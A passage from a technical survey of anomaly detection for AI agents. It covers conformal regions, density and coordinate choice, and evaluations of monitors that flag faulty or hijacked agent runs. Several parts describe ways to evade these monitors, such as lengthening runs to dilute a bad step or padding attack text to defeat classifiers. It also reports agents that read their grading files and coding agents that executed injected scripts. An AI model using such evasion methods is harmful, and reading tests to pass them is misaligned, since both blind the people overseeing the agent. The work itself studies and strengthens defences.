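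Gao and colleagues do better with a polynomial-time algorithm that returns an ellipsoid. For a target coverage of 1 − α and a tolerance η, it needs on the order of d²/η² independent runs. For a fixed target and tolerance, the ratio of the ellipsoid's volume to that of the smallest ball with coverage slightly above 1 − α + η is at most exp(√d), up to lower-order factors in the exponent. The best earlier guarantee was roughly exp(d/ln d).

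This result depends on returning an ellipsoid rather than a ball. For any constant c > 0, the paper proves that it is NP-hard to always return a ball whose radius is within a factor of 1 + d^(−c) of the best. The ellipsoid achieves a factor of roughly 1 + d^(−1/2) when compared by the dth root of volume, which for balls is equivalent to comparing radii. The difficult cases occur when the runs inside the best ball lie close to a lower-dimensional flat surface. If the runs instead spread about equally in all directions, the algorithm can find a ball whose volume is within a constant factor of the best.

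For a 768-dimensional embedding, exp(√d) is about a trillion, which corresponds to a radius only 3.6% too large. The full bound is looser because the excess in radius is also proportional to 1/(η(1 − α)). If an operator wants 95% coverage and compares the result with the best ball at 99%, then η = 0.04. If the unstated constants equal 1, the algorithm needs about 370 million runs, which would take the refund shop 500 years to collect. The radius bound is then 1.95 times the best radius, hardly better than the crude method's factor of 2.

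The algorithm also has a conformal version. Its coverage guarantee holds for any number of runs, as long as they are exchangeable, and only the guarantee about volume needs the hundreds of millions of runs.

### Finding the best ellipsoid

A ball fits poorly when features are correlated or vary by different amounts. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, compares its results with the best ellipsoid. Describing an ellipsoid takes 20 numbers with 5 features and 296,064 with 768. With a log of n runs and d features, the error in coverage from using a finite log can be of order d/√n. If the constant is 1, keeping this error to one percentage point takes 250,000 runs with 5 features and 5.9 billion with 768.

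The difficulty also depends on the axis ratio ρ, the length of the best ellipsoid's longest axis divided by that of its shortest. If that ellipsoid leaves out a share α of the runs, the algorithm lets the operator pick a number t between 0 and 1 and returns an ellipsoid that

- leaves out at most a share of order α/t
- has at most (4ρ)^(2t(1+1/d)) times the best volume per dimension, again measured by the dth root

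A smaller t gives a tighter region but leaves out more normal runs. With 768 dimensions, an axis ratio of 10, α = 1% and t = 0.1, the share of normal runs left out can rise to around 10%, and the ellipsoid's average width across its axes can still be about twice that of the best ellipsoid. With t = 0.01, the average width is within about 8% of the best, but the bound on coverage becomes useless.

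If ρ has no limit, it is NP-hard to guarantee any nontrivial volume factor. An operator should expect thin ellipsoids if runs lie near a low-dimensional flat surface, so an assumption that makes density estimation easier can make this computation harder. Finding a flat surface that contains every run is simple linear algebra, but finding one of a given dimension that contains 99% of them is much harder because the algorithm must also work out which 1% to ignore. Gao and colleagues also show that some dependence on ρ remains even if the algorithm is allowed to leave out slightly more runs than the best ellipsoid does. That result assumes the small-set expansion conjecture, an unproved but well-studied claim in complexity theory.

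These hardness results concern worst-case data. If normal runs follow a single bell curve, the smallest region is an ellipsoid that can be computed directly from their mean and covariances, without a search. An operator can fit such an ellipsoid to an embedding and calibrate it, but it may be far larger than necessary if the bell curve describes the runs poorly.

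## How does the representation of behavior change the region?

Suppose the refund shop's normal refunds follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median refund is $50 and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. If the shop records refunds in dollars, the smallest interval with 95% coverage runs from about $1.30 to $259. If it records the logarithm of each amount instead, the smallest interval, converted back to dollars, runs from about $7 to $355. Both intervals have exactly 95% coverage, but a $300 refund is normal only by the second and a $3 refund is normal only by the first.

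Each interval leaves out 5% of normal refunds, but only half of those refunds are the same. The choice also affects which faults the shop catches. Suppose a bug makes the agent misplace the decimal point:

| Smallest 95% interval | Detection power, refunds ten times too large | Detection power, refunds ten times too small |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 to $259 (dollars) | 74% | 9% |
| $7 to $355 (log dollars) | 63% | 63% |

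### Why the interval moves

If z = f(x) is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, the density of z at f(x) is

p(x) / |f′(x)|

With several features, the Jacobian determinant replaces f′. Its absolute value is the factor by which f scales a small volume, so the density falls where f moves runs farther apart and rises where f moves them closer together.

For the logarithm, f′(x) = 1/x, so the density per unit of log dollars is x times the density per dollar. Per dollar, normal refunds are about 4 times as dense near $2 as near $300, but per unit of log dollars they are about 36 times as dense near $300 as near $2.

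Let x be a refund in dollars and u = ln(x/50), which has a standard normal distribution. In log dollars, the smallest interval containing 95% of refunds runs from u = −1.96 to 1.96, or $7 to $355. In dollars, the density is proportional to exp(−u²/2 − u), which is a constant times exp(−(u + 1)²/2). The smallest 95% interval in dollars has equal density at both ends, so its ends are equally far from u = −1 (about $18). It runs from u = −3.65 to 1.65, or $1.30 to $259.

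A linear change of representation, such as switching from dollars to cents, scales every small volume by the same factor, so it doesn't change how runs rank by density.

The effect can be larger in real analyses than in the refund example. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) described simulated particle collisions by the masses of two jets (sprays of particles). They estimated the density once from the masses and once from their logarithms, and each time selected the 1% of collisions with the lowest density. The two selections overlapped by only about 20%.

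### Any ranking is possible

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows how much the choice of representation can change the region, even when the true density is known.

The simplest case makes every run equally normal. If the shop replaces each refund with its percentile among normal refunds, the new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any part of that range with a total length of 0.95 is then a smallest region with 95% coverage. With several features, the shop can replace the first with its percentile, the second with its percentile among runs that have the same value of the first, and so on, which spreads the runs evenly over a cube.

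They prove in their first proposition that an invertible map can give the runs almost any density. The map stretches one feature by a local factor of p(x)/s(x), where p is the original density and s is any continuous function that stays above some positive number. The change-of-variables formula divides p(x) by this factor, so the new density at each run is s(x). If s is low where p is high, the ranking reverses, and the runs that were the most normal become the most suspicious.

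Fixing the distribution in advance, for example by training a representation in which normal runs always follow a standard bell curve, does not prevent this when there are two or more features. The second proposition shows that, for any two runs, there is an invertible map that exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The proof maps the runs to a uniform distribution, rotates a small neighborhood containing both points so that they trade places, and then maps everything back.

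Le Lan and Dinh judge these results by the principle that, with unlimited data, an invertible change of representation should not affect which runs count as abnormal, because it loses no information. Their second proposition implies that no method can satisfy this principle from normal runs alone, unless its envelope contains every run or none. Otherwise, a change of representation can swap a run inside the envelope with one outside it while leaving the data looking the same as before. The method must then draw the same region, so the run that counted as normal now counts as abnormal, and the other now counts as normal.

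The maps in these proofs are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose features to mislead a detector. But dollars and the logarithm of dollars are both ordinary choices of feature, and engineers often choose the format of activity logs for reasons unrelated to detection.

### Choosing the reference measure openly

The best reply to the criticism came long before it, in 2005, when Steinwart and colleagues wrote that the reference measure µ and the density level together are a model of the anomalies. If µ is defined on the runs themselves rather than on the coordinates the log uses, changing coordinates does not change the region. The density of normal runs and the density of µ are both divided by the same Jacobian factor, so their ratio stays the same. A shop that stores log dollars can still get the $1.30 to $259 interval if it weights each log unit by the amount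 in dollars.

The two intervals therefore reflect different guesses about faulty refunds. Measuring refund size in dollars assumes as many faulty refunds between $100 and $200 as between $200 and $300, while measuring it in log dollars assumes as many between $1 and $10 as between $10 and $100. A manager at the shop could have an opinion about which guess is more realistic without knowing any statistics.

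Likelihood-ratio methods rank runs by p(x)/q(x), where q is an explicit guess at the density of abnormal runs. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, call q a proxy and show that many apparently different detectors are likelihood ratios with different proxies. The plain density is one of them, with a constant q. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) makes the same point about detectors for text. Other proxies come from unrelated datasets, deliberately corrupted normal data, or a model that captures only local detail.

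If the decimal-point bug only ever makes the agent pay ten times too much, the best region with 95% coverage contains every refund up to $259, which is almost the dollar interval. If the bug causes tenfold overpayments and underpayments equally often, the best region is exactly the log-dollar interval, because the ratio then depends only on the distance from the median in log dollars.

This reply removes the dependence on coordinates but not the need for outside knowledge. Le Lan and Dinh, who recommend density ratios, point out that someone must still guess how anomalies are distributed. If the guess is wrong, the region can miss anomalies. For example, the region built for overpayments has no lower limit, so it catches no underpayments. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses a proxy because the true distribution of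 anomalies is unknown, and Zhang and Wischik leave open how to find a proxy that works against many kinds of anomaly.

Steinwart and colleagues show that an operator needs only samples from µ, not a formula for it. The operator labels the logged runs as one class, generates artificial runs from µ as the other, and trains a classifier to separate them. For the refund agent, the artificial runs could be copies of real ones with wrong amounts or recipients. The operator can also compare envelopes this way, because the classifier's error on fresh examples measures how close an envelope is to the best one for that µ. Steinwart and colleagues know of no reliable way to estimate, from logged runs alone, how much an envelope differs from the true level set, and they believe that none can exist.

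Data can replace the guess if unreviewed runs contain enough faults. Kasieczka and colleagues trained a classifier to tell purely normal points from a mixed batch in which 10% were abnormal, much like the comparison of vetted and unreviewed refunds. The classifier performed equally well in three coordinate systems. Two detectors trained only on normal points worked in the original coordinates, failed after a percentile transformation, and in the third system rated abnormal points as more normal than normal ones. However, the classifier is fully independent of coordinates only in theory, because with limited data some coordinates are easier to learn from.

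### Runs that become the same point

An invertible map keeps all the information in a run, but most representations of agent runs discard some of it, and no choice of µ can recover that information.

Coverage survives this loss, since calibration works with any score fixed in advance, but detection power has a ceiling. For every region in the representation,

detection power − false-alarm rate ≤ D

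where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that abnormal and normal runs assign to any set of points. For refunds to strangers that match ordinary refunds on every feature, D = 0, so an envelope with a 1% false-alarm rate catches only 1% of them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show this with images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to detect dogs. The network was not trained to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. A detector based on distance from the normal data ranked a random dog as more abnormal than a random normal image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

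To estimate the best possible detection performance, they also trained a linear classifier on both normal and abnormal features, which a real detector could not do. It still made errors on their hardest image collection, even with features from a very large network. A more flexible classifier might have found further differences.

Keeping every feature also causes problems, because irrelevant features make faults in the relevant ones harder to detect. With two independent Gaussian features and a 5% false-alarm rate, the smallest region catches 77% of faults that raise one feature by three standard deviations. With 20 features it catches about 36%, and with 768 about 8%. Li and colleagues found the same problem in image features. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average, but they needed the abnormal images to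 find those directions. Directions chosen for one kind of abnormal image worsened detection of other kinds.

### Dense places that runs never visit

In high dimensions, normal runs may never fall near the point where their distribution is densest. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, explain this with a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. The density is highest at the center, but almost every sample lies at a distance of about √d from it. With 768 standardized features, that distance is about 28. The density is far lower there, but a thin shell at that distance has so much more volume than the region near the center that it holds nearly all the probability.

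A badly chosen density threshold can therefore exclude almost every ordinary run. Suppose the shop keeps all points with density at least 1% of the maximum. With 2 Gaussian features, this region covers 99% of ordinary runs. With 20 it covers about 2%, and with 768 practically none. Setting the threshold by coverage avoids the problem because the region then grows until it reaches the shell.

The resulting ball still includes the empty center. A run whose 768 features all equal their averages would pass, although no normal run looks like that. In an agent, a fault might produce something similar by replacing varied replies with one bland template. To catch such cases, Nalisnick and colleagues use the typical set, which information theorists define as the set of sequences x₁, …, x_N that satisfy

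|−(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H| ≤ ε

Here H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over normal data. A run can be atypical because its density is too low or too high. For a single run with standardized Gaussian features, the typical set is a shell with a radius of about √d.

The typical set is larger than the smallest region with the same coverage. With 768 features, a shell that leaves out 2.5% of runs on each side has about 400 times the volume of the ball that covers 95% of runs, although its outer radius is only 0.8% larger. The shell has slightly less power to detect runs that are too far from the center, but more power to detect runs that are too close to it.

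Typicality also depends on the coordinates. In Le Lan and Dinh's uniform distribution over a cube, every point has the same density, so every point is typical. Li and colleagues add that different notions of typicality can behave very differently, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

### Sequences and run length

Counting tool-call patterns avoids volumes, but the counts depend on what the shop treats as the same action. In the refund agent's log, 3% of normal runs have a double look-up and 2% have a double refund. Suppose the shop starts to record whether each look-up used an order number or an email address, and each is equally likely every time. The double look-up splits into four patterns of 0.75% each, while the double refund, which contains one look-up, splits into two of 1% each. The double refund now ranks as more normal than the double look-up, although the agent hasn't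 changed. Le Lan and Dinh note that similar choices arise when a language model's tokenizer divides text into units.

Run length causes a bigger distortion. The probability of a sequence is a product over its steps, so its surprise in bits, −log₂ p, is a sum. If ordinary tokens average 1 bit each, a 100-token run has about 100 bits of surprise and a 2,500-token run has about 2,500, so a threshold on total surprise mostly flags long runs.

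Dividing by length creates the opposite problem. Suppose each token's surprise has a standard deviation of 2 bits and tokens are independent. The short run's average then has a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, and the long run's has a standard deviation of 0.04. A threshold of 1.3 bits per token flags about 7% of normal short runs and almost no long ones. A bad step that adds 50 bits raises the short run's average by 0.5 bits, which is easy to see, but raises the long run's by only 0.02. An attacker who can make a run longer can therefore hide a bad step.

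An operator can correct for the changing spread by subtracting the expected total and dividing by the square root of the length. This equalizes the false alarm rate across run lengths, but the same 50 bits count for 2.5 standard deviations in the short run and only 0.5 in the long one. Scoring each run by its most surprising step keeps the bad step detectable, but long runs are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

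The reference measure is again part of the explanation. With four tools, 1,024 of the 1,364 possible patterns of up to five calls have exactly five calls, so counting patterns equally assumes that about 75% of abnormal runs have the maximum length. The shop could instead give each length the same total weight and so rank runs of T calls by log₂ p + 2T.

One of the proxies Zhang and Wischik describe generalizes this correction. It ranks inputs by log₂ p(x) + L(x), where L(x) is the number of bits a standard compression program needs to store x. For calls with no regularity, L is about 2T. A loop of fifty identical refund calls compresses to almost nothing, so L adds little to its score and the loop looks abnormal.

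### Comparing representations of agent runs

**Feature counts** take the least computation. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) uses 42 features that describe the prompt, session, tools, context and trajectory. The trajectory features alone performed nearly as well as all 42. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, summarizes each run with statistics such as the mean and maximum duration of model calls and the number of tokens they used. Such statistics can reveal a loop, but they don't record what the agent wrote or whom it paid.

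**Entropy features** summarize how varied the behavior is. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, defines action entropy as

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of steps that are action a. Tool entropy applies the same formula to tools. Trajectory entropy applies it to whole sequences, so it describes a collection of runs and not a single one. A refund run with four different calls has an action entropy of 2 bits in any order, even if the agent pays first and looks up the order afterward.

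The patterns in the refund agent's log have a trajectory entropy of about 1.7 bits. If the most common pattern, which ends in a refund, swapped frequencies with the second most common, which doesn't, the entropy would stay the same even though most customers would stop getting refunds.

Arigbabu presents these quantities as descriptions, not measures of quality. In one test, agents built with two different software frameworks had identical action, tool and trajectory entropies because both logs went through the same five-step template. Arigbabu warns that the matching entropies are not evidence that the agents behaved identically.

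**Tool-call sequences** keep the order of steps but drop amounts, recipients and text unless the operator adds them.

**Execution graphs** also record how steps depend on each other. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) represents each tool call as a node. Edges connect consecutive calls, and they also connect a call to any later call whose arguments repeat part of its response. For the refund agent, the second kind of edge could show that the refund went to the account in the order record. A payment to a stranger might lack this edge, so the graph could expose a fault that the five features hide. But the rule for adding these edges matches only exact text near the start of a response, and it skips responses longer than 1,000 characters.

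Zavrak tests two ways of describing each node. The metadata version has one number per available tool plus two more, for a total of 36 in the main dataset. One of the extra numbers is a hash, a scrambled code computed from the call's arguments. Similar arguments get unrelated hashes, so distances along that coordinate are meaningless, and a $38 refund may lie closer to a file deletion than to a $39 refund.

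The content version replaces the metadata with a text embedding of 768 numbers, half for the arguments and half for the response. Classifiers trained on labeled attacks did much better with content than with metadata alone.

*TRACE* (2026), which detects anomalies in security data, illustrates two further limits of graphs. Reducing the size of large graphs may affect the results, and an alarm about a whole graph doesn't identify the node or edge that triggered it.

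Text embeddings can capture content that nobody thought to turn into a feature, but they can also miss details. Zavrak's embeddings ignore everything after the first 512 characters of each text, and two messages that differ only in an account number may have almost the same embedding. The reference measure is also harder to justify for embeddings. A manager can say whether faulty refunds are more likely to be spread evenly in dollars or in log dollars, but nobody has a comparable intuition about a single coordinate of an embedding.

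**System-level events** record what happens on a machine, such as opening a file or visiting a web address. Little work represents agents' behavior this way, and the closest example isn't an anomaly detector. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) represents desktop events as graph nodes with 832 numbers each: 768 for the text, 32 for the type of node and 32 computed from log(1 + s), where s is the number of seconds since the previous event. The logarithm makes the step from one second to one minute almost as large as the step from one minute to one hour. In plain seconds, the second step would be 60 times as large. Using the logarithm instead of plain seconds helps determine which pauses look unusual, as using log dollars did for refunds.

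| Representation | Typical size | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Feature counts | 5 to 42 numbers per run | wording, recipients, anything nobody chose to measure |
| Entropy features | a few numbers per run or group of runs | which actions the agent took, and their order |
| Tool-call sequence | one symbol per call | amounts, recipients, text |
| Execution graph with metadata | number of tools + 2 per call | content, and links that the matching rule misses |
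| Text embedding | 768 numbers per call | text after the cutoff, small differences in wording |
| System-level events | 832 numbers per event | the agent's reasons, and actions that leave no trace on the machine |

*MAADBench* also tests giving a language model the complete log, along with a description of the task and possible anomalies. This omits the least information about the agent's behavior, but by itself it only judges each run and does not produce a region with known coverage.

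### Learning a smaller region in an embedding

If an embedding's coordinates have no natural scale, an operator can learn one from data. Alkhatib and Tay (2026), in *Contrastive Conformal Sets*, start from an embedding and draw a region around a reference point z₀. The region should contain the embeddings of similar items and exclude those of dissimilar ones. For an agent, similar items might be repeated runs of the same request, although the paper's experiments use images and simulated points. One version of the region is

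{z : Σⱼ (mⱼ |zⱼ − z₀ⱼ|)^pⱼ ≤ t}

The scales mⱼ set how much each coordinate counts, and the exponents pⱼ set the region's shape, from rounded to box-like. The method learns both on training data, either by minimizing volume or by excluding as many dissimilar examples as possible. It then sets the threshold t on separate calibration data, so the usual conformal guarantee holds for any learned shape.

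On a standard collection of images in 100 classes, all the regions had coverage close to the 95% target, but they differed widely in size and in how many dissimilar images they excluded:

| Region | Dissimilar images excluded | Log volume per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 43.1% | 0.45 |
| Ellipsoid from the data's covariance | 16.8% | −1.88 |
| Learned by minimizing volume | 51.0% | −0.36 |
| Learned by excluding dissimilar images | 82.5% | −1.30 |

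The ellipsoid was the smallest of these regions but excluded the fewest dissimilar images. Its average width was about a tenth of the ball's, yet it excluded less than half as many dissimilar images as the ball did. An even spread was therefore a poor model of the dissimilar images in this embedding.

Alkhatib and Tay prove that the smallest region excludes the most, but only within a nested family, where each region contains all the smaller ones. There, the result means only that the lowest threshold with enough coverage is best. It doesn't show that a small ellipsoid beats a larger ball. Minimizing volume still did better than the plain ball, so it can help when no abnormal examples are available. But the large improvement, from 43.1% to 82.5%, required examples of what the region should exclude.

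## How well do learned envelopes detect faults in AI agents?

Security researchers estimated envelopes of normal behavior long before AI agents existed. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) that programs made in normal operation, and treated unfamiliar sequences as signs of an intrusion. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson argued that few network operators used anomaly detection, despite years of research, because normal traffic varies enormously, errors have serious consequences, an unusual event isn't necessarily an attack, and researchers lack good data for testing. The same problems come up with AI agents.

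### Envelopes learned from normal runs

The closest counterpart to the Unix method is *TraceAegis*, which learns from the tool calls of normal runs. It sorts an agent's tools into levels by the order in which normal runs call them, then cuts each run into chains that pass through the levels in order. A language model summarizes the conditions under which each chain occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to an orthopedics referral. A new run triggers an alarm if it contains an unfamiliar chain, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions.

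The researchers tested this on two simulated agents, one that refers patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half had a familiar order but the wrong content, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain.

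With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the system caught 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic runs. Without the learned rules, the same model caught 233. The published scores imply that the test set also had 300 normal runs and that about ten of them triggered false alarms, a rate of 3.3%. The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the purchasing agent and 36% for Gemma 3 27B on the clinic agent.

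The representation matters even more than the language model. Removing the levels and keeping runs whole cut GPT-OSS-120B's detection power on the clinic agent from 97% to 58% and raised its implied false-alarm rate from about 8% to 74%.

Operators can't set this system's false-alarm rate, because it outputs a verdict rather than a score with an adjustable threshold. Its envelope also only grows. Later runs can't remove a relation between two tools once the system has learned it, so a single faulty run in the log can widen the envelope permanently.

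The researchers also tested the system on a vulnerability-scanning agent in use at a technology company. The system caught 132 (94%) of 140 staged attacks meant to disturb the agent's sequence of actions. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for this test, so the detection rate is hard to interpret.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small neural network on 5,752 good runs to reconstruct a run's sequence of steps and to match each run with its task. A run gets a high anomaly score if the network reconstructs it badly or if the run fits its task poorly. To create abnormal runs, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into good ones. One such step closed the music app during a search for new releases.

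The study's main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of faults that are detected). The network scored 0.88 on one collection of runs and 0.94 on the other, and took 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor. The best language model that Advani tried as a judge scored 0.95 overall, against the network's 0.92, but took about 600 milliseconds per run.

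The results imply a false-alarm rate of about 5% on 1,000 good runs held out of training. Advani chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on a validation set with equal numbers of good runs and synthetic anomalies, rather than aiming for a particular false-alarm rate. An operator who sees few real anomalies would want a much higher threshold.

Advani also tried standard methods on these runs, after averaging the embeddings of each run's steps into one point. The one-class SVM had an F1 score of 0.55, lower than the 0.63 it would have scored by flagging every run. Its precision was 45%, and about 46% of the test runs were abnormal, so its alarms were no more informative than random ones. Advani's explanation is that averaging dilutes a single bad step until the run looks normal.

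On two test sets from other sources, the network caught 92% of 184 real failed runs and 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark. But neither set contained normal runs, so a network that flagged everything unfamiliar would have done just as well. Some of these alarms may have been caused by a different log format instead of a fault.

### Thresholds for steps and thresholds for runs

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the procedure of fitting a score on normal runs and setting a conformal threshold on others. They collected 103 successful runs from an agent built on the language model Qwen3.5-27B and represented each step by the model's internal activations, compressed to 64 numbers. A neural network learned how these numbers change from step to step in successful runs. The score of a new step is the squared distance between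 its numbers and the network's prediction.

This study used real faults from 88 other tasks that the same agent failed. The researchers marked by hand the steps that contributed to each failure, and the method had to find those steps in runs already known to have failed. On average, 44% of the steps it flagged were faulty, and it found 48% of the faulty steps. Its F1 score was 0.435, compared with 0.181 for GPT-5. The one-class SVM and a method that isolates points with random splits both scored 0.411, even though they assess each step separately. Learning how successful runs unfold therefore added little to checking whether each step was unusual on its own.

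Real faults also seem much harder to find than synthetic ones. The method ranked a faulty step above another step in the same run only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These scores aren't directly comparable with Advani's, because finding the faulty step is harder than finding the faulty run.

Yeh and colleagues set their threshold so that about 20% of the steps in held-out successful runs exceed it, and they describe this as a formal guarantee. It has several weaknesses:

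- **The rate is per step.** Successful runs averaged about seven steps. If steps were independent, 79% of successful runs would contain at least one flagged step.
- **Steps in the same run aren't exchangeable.** *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's earlier decisions change the distribution of its later states, so standard conformal methods don't directly cover them.
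- **The calibration runs also influenced training.** The researchers used them to decide when to stop training the network, so the score was not fixed in advance.
- **Nobody checked the rate on new successful runs.** Both test sets contained only failures.

Giving each run a single score, such as the highest score among its steps, solves the first two problems. The guarantee then requires only that whole runs are exchangeable, however strongly the steps depend on each other. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies a version of this to robots, with a threshold that varies during the run. It limits the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a successful run, although the guarantee is only approximate when the robot faces new tasks. Yeh and colleagues had roughly 20 calibration runs, so the lowest false-alarm rate they could guarantee for whole runs is about 5%.

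A detector's false alarm rate can be much higher per task than per tool output. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors that look for malicious instructions in the text that tools return to an agent. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs on the AgentDojo benchmark. Because a task involves several outputs, the detector would have stopped 69% of harmless tasks.

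### Detectors that use labeled faults or fixed rules

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a detector on both successful and failed runs, so it isn't an envelope. After each step, it estimates the probability that the run will fail soon. They set the threshold for whole runs using successful runs kept out of training. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. They also report the actual false-alarm rates on new runs and note that the false-alarm guarantee holds only on average.

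DeepLog and LogBERT, two older anomaly detectors for ordinary software logs, score a run by the average surprise of its events. With thresholds set in the same way as the new detector's, they caught between 8% and 56% of failed runs on three of the four benchmarks. A simpler method that counts each activity caught most failures on those benchmarks, but its alarms came just before the runs ended, too late to be of much use. The new detector's advantage probably comes partly from the labels and partly from its richer representation, which includes the text of each step.

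In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model entirely on labeled runs, half of them with synthetic faults. To create a fault, they changed one step of a good run, for example by giving a tool the wrong argument, and had a language model continue from there. The resulting dataset had 63,484 runs, of which they kept 10% for testing. The fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 81.8%, averaged over normal and abnormal runs, while the best model without this training scored 70.4%. The fine-tuned model also identified the faulty step in 54% of cases, compared with at most 9% for the others.

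These scores imply that the detector misclassified roughly 17% of its test runs, which is a lot given that it was trained on tens of thousands of faults made by the same procedure. In that procedure, a language model rewrote the end of each faulty run but not of the normal ones, so the detector could have learned to recognize the language model's style as well as the faults.

Like the Unix work, *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) monitors system calls. An agent's own log may contain a single entry for running a script, while the system calls show every file the script opens and every server it contacts. However, *AgentSpy* detects attacks with fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys, so this part of the system is a declared envelope.

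In one test, a coding agent received instructions containing hidden malicious scripts and carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. The rules caught 14 of these attacks. The four they missed were backdoors that added an outside address to a project's settings, which the agent was permitted to edit. The rules raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without an attack, but that is only enough runs to establish, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 9%.

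Another part of their study could form the basis of an estimated envelope. They summarized each run by the commands, files and servers it used, and compared repeated runs of the same task. In 92% of comparisons, runs in a group of three from one task were more similar to each other than runs in a group that mixed two tasks, though the second task was always the one whose required skills differed most from the first's. This shows that the summary captures something stable about a task, but not that it can detect faults.

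In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose RiskGate, a system that combines several statistical monitors. One compares the recent distribution of an agent's actions with a reference distribution, and another looks for suspicious sequences, such as five transfers just below a reporting limit. They argue case by case that these monitors would respond to known kinds of agent failure, but they leave quantitative evaluation to later work.

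| Study | What the detector learns from | Abnormal runs in the tests | False alarms on new normal runs | Finite-sample guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceAegis* | normal runs | generated, plus staged attacks | about 1% to 36% | none |
| Advani | normal runs, with a threshold set on synthetic faults | synthetic, plus real failures | about 5% | none |
| Yeh and colleagues | successful runs | real failures | not measured | per step, not checked |
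| Huang and colleagues | successful and failed runs | real failures | measured against a 10% target | per run, on average |
| Liu and colleagues | normal runs and synthetic faults | synthetic | not reported separately | none |
| Bühler and colleagues | fixed rules | staged attacks | 0 of 32 | none |
| Marín and Chaudhary | reference behavior | no quantitative test | not measured | not tested |

None of the envelopes learned only from normal runs has a guarantee that anyone has checked on new normal runs. Such a check would take little effort, because the method is simple and requires no faulty runs.

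### What the detectors may be learning instead

High scores on a benchmark can come from accidental differences between its normal and abnormal runs. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several classifiers on labeled attacks from AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo. Every classifier did about as well as chance at ranking hijacked runs as more suspicious than normal ones.

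The same kinds of classifier could learn the task when trained on AgentDojo, where they ranked a random hijacked run above a random normal one between 74% and 99.6% of the time. The best classifier was a simple one that counts words, and it had mostly learned to spot the benchmark's attack text. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no normal run. On AgentDrift, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of normal runs but under 5% of attacked ones.

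Attackers can control some of the clues that classifiers use to detect them. In AgentDrift, tools returned shorter text in attacked runs, and the classifiers relied on this difference. Adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's text cut one classifier's detection power from 77% to 3% and another's from 68% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test whether the longer attacks would still fool the agent.

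These were classifiers rather than envelopes, but envelopes can have the same weaknesses. An envelope trained on one kind of log may flag another kind because of its format. It may also depend on information about the agent's tools. One classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% when the researchers hid all tool names at test time.

The normal runs used for testing matter just as much. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but it flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs on one agent benchmark and 67% on another. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose false-alarm rate the researchers had first measured on attacked sessions in which a defense had worked. On ordinary sessions, the detector flagged every case in which the agent recalled a stored fact and then sent a message, because its features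 did not include the recipient. Zavrak cites another detector that learned from 35,000 synthetic runs and flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

Successful runs can also be flawed training data, because some include unacceptable behavior. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test. In six of these combinations, the agent had read the files used to grade it. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs of a retail agent against five rules and found violations in 21. Such behavior would fall inside an envelope if it was common enough in the training data, like the refund agent's skipped photo checks.

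### From benchmark scores to daily alarms

Abnormal runs are also far more common in benchmarks than they are likely to be in practice. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, they made up between 16% and 86% of the test runs. If π is the share of harmful runs, the share of alarms that are real is

precision = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

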